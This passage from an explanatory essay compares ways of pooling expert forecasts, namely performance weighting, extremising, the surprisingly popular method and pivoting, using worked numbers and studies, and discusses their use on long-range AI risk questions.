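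Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) compared these weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Cooke's method did better in 32 of them when both were judged on the same questions used to set the weights. Because this test was lenient, they also set the weights using 80% of the test questions and judged the results on the rest. Cooke's method then did better in 26 studies, on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. Its ranges were much narrower than those from equal weights, but their stated probabilities were less reliable.

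Performance weights don't correct for shared sources. If the two experts with the best test results learned from the same papers, the weights will make the pooled answer depend more on those papers. A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the experts' own answers. The three forecasters guessed 28, 34 and 52, and the true score was 60, so even giving all the weight to the closest guess would have left an error of 8.

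For AI, organisers could use test questions about benchmark scores or company revenues. The resulting weights should help with similar forecasts a year or two ahead. They would be a poor guide to extinction risk, because short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

### Moving a pooled probability towards 0 or 1

Averaging probabilities can make a group too cautious. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and ten people each have a separate piece of evidence for it that is right 70% of the time. Each of them says 70%, so the average is also 70%, but the ten pieces together make the claim 99.98% likely. Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1.

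adjusted odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

In this case, an *a* of 10 gives the right answer. If all ten people had the same piece of evidence, the right answer would be 70% and *a* should be 1. So choosing *a* requires judging how much evidence the experts share, which outsiders usually don't know.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) gave another reason to extremise. Random errors tend to pull an average towards 50%, because someone who ought to say 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. The Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, extremised its pooled forecasts of world events and found that this improved their accuracy.

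The same adjustment makes a shared error worse. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. An *a* of 2.5 would have lowered the forecast to about 1 in 12,000.

Extremising can also push a forecast in the wrong direction, because it moves probabilities away from 50% even when the experts started from a different probability. Suppose two experts both begin with a 5% probability for a disaster, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 20%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of (1/4) ÷ (1/19), or 4.75, so the two together raise the probability to about 54%. Extremising the experts' average of 20% with an *a* of 2 would lower it to about 6%. For unlikely disasters, organisers would therefore have to estimate both how much evidence the experts share and what probability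 they started from.

### The answer that is more popular than people expected

Performance weights and extremising both rely on past questions with known answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that needs no such questions. Respondents answer a question and predict how other people will answer it. The organisers then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than respondents predicted.

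One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because they knew Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state. The minority who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg. They also expected to be outnumbered, while people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. The share who said yes was therefore lower than the average prediction, so the surprisingly popular answer was no, which is correct.

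To show why votes and confidence are not enough, Prelec and colleagues modeled two questions that produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite answers. Two-thirds of people say yes to each. The questions differ in what respondents know about how people would vote under each possible answer. For the Philadelphia question, where the correct answer is no, about 95% would say yes if yes were correct, and 67% would if it weren't. For a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the figures are 67% and 17%.

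| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of people who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of people who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Each person's prediction lies between the two possible vote shares, because they aren't certain which answer is right. The actual share is therefore below the predictions if the right answer is no and above them if it is yes.

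Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 judgements where people also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence and 22% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, although the 22% difference could have been due to chance.

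Of these examples, the art prices are the closest to a problem of shared information. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they are reluctant to value any particular work above that. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Everyone had used the same fact about prices, and the vote counted it once for each person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price once about 25% of the professionals voted for it, instead of 50%.

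The method reduced errors about state capitals by 48%, but errors on the general knowledge questions by only 14%. For most of those questions, respondents predicted a nearly even split, which left little room for a surprise. The method also can't correct for misleading evidence. If everyone has read the same mistaken experiment, the votes will look the same as if the experiment were right.

The method might suit a claim about AI that most experts are too cautious to endorse. In an earlier example, forecasters endorsed 20% of the precise, alarming claims that were true and 2% of those that were false. If they know these rates, they will predict that between 2% and 20% of the panel will endorse such a claim. If 20% then endorse it, the claim is surprisingly popular, and the method accepts it even though four in five forecasters reject it.

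Real AI experts don't know how many of their colleagues would expect a takeover if one were coming, or how many would if one weren't. They may misjudge what their colleagues think. If 30% of a panel expects a catastrophe and the panel's average guess of that share is 15%, catastrophe is the surprisingly popular answer, even if the guess is low only because worried people keep quiet at work. If people instead underestimate the number of sceptics, the sceptical answer will win. Respondents could also rig the result by predicting too few votes for the answer they want, so Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding honest answers with a scoring rule.

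### Pivoting

Pivoting applies the same extra question to numerical estimates. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) asked respondents for their own best estimate and for their prediction of the average estimate of everyone else. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction shows how far private information has moved the group's estimates away from the information everyone shares.

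Suppose the true value is 60, but the information all the experts share suggests 40. Each expert also has private information, which suggests 60 on average, and weights the two equally. Their estimates therefore average 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 50.

An expert predicting the others' answers knows that they have the shared 40 but hasn't seen their private information. Her best guess is that their private information points, on average, to her own estimate. If her estimate is 50, she predicts that the others' answers will average 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50, or 45. Across a large panel, the experts' estimates average 50 and their predictions of one another's estimates average 45.

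Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives Palley and Soll's formula for correcting the estimates of a large panel:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction) / (p × w)

Here p is the share of experts who have private information and w is the weight they give it. With p at 1 and w at 0.5, the corrected estimate is 50 + 5/0.5, or 60, which is the true value. Someone who wrongly thought w was 0.25 would get 70, an error as large as the one pivoting was meant to remove.

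Organisers rarely know p or w. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap once. Rilling's neutral pivot adds it twice. He proves that two is the largest fixed multiple that is never expected to do worse than the simple average in a large panel, whatever p and w are. The next table shows how these methods perform when the shared information says 40, the truth is 60 and every expert has some private information.

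| Weight on private information | Average estimate | Average prediction of others | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 45.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 62.4 |

Both pivots help least when experts rely almost entirely on shared information, which is when the average most needs correcting. If they have no private information, the gap is zero and pivoting changes nothing.

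Rilling compared the methods using data from 12 experiments. When people guessed the calories in pictures of food, the simple average had a typical error of 419 calories, compared with 399 for the minimal pivot and 382 for the neutral pivot. The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all 12 experiments, although in two of them the difference could easily have been due to chance. For basketball games, it reduced the typical error by 3% at most.

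Rilling could calculate the best multiple for each experiment only once he knew the answers. It was above 2 in nine experiments and above 5 in six. In the ideal model, a multiple of 5 means that private information has moved the average only a fifth of the way from the shared information to the truth. Shared information therefore seems to have strongly influenced these crowds, and even the neutral pivot usually corrected too little.

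The guarantee doesn't hold when the better-informed people all have the same private information. In one such experiment in Rilling's data, people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads. The simple average was typically wrong by 9.3 percentage points and the neutral pivot by 8.5, a difference that could have been due to chance. Staff at an AI company who have all seen the same unpublished results are in a similar position. An error in those results would affect all their estimates, and pivoting could then move the panel's answer further from the truth.

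The method is also weaker for extreme probabilities. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot helped most when a coin was close to fair and less when it nearly always landed on the same side. Many of the AI questions that matter most to people are about events that experts consider very unlikely or almost certain.

### AI questions that won't resolve soon

Organisers who use performance weights or extremising on a question about 2040 have to assume that what worked on short-term questions will work on this one. The surprisingly popular method and pivoting avoid that assumption because they take all their information from the current panel. Prelec and colleagues say the surprisingly popular method can even handle questions that nobody will ever settle, such as what would have happened under a different policy. They suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence",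 since a panel can't be expected to know more than the evidence shows.

Either method would fit into a Delphi study, but only in the first round. Once panellists have seen a histogram of everyone's ratings, they can simply repeat it when asked to predict the others' answers. Suppose first-round panellists put the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe at 21.5% on average, and expected the others to average 17%. The minimal pivot would raise the estimate to 26%. If they had expected the others to average 26%, it would lower the estimate to 17%.

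Nobody could check for years whether the adjustment had helped. But organisers could try the same method with the same panel on questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores, to find out whether AI experts can predict one another's answers. They could also ask in the first round which reports, tests and people each rating relies on. Readers could then see how many of the 120 ratings for dangerous capabilities rely on the same few sources.
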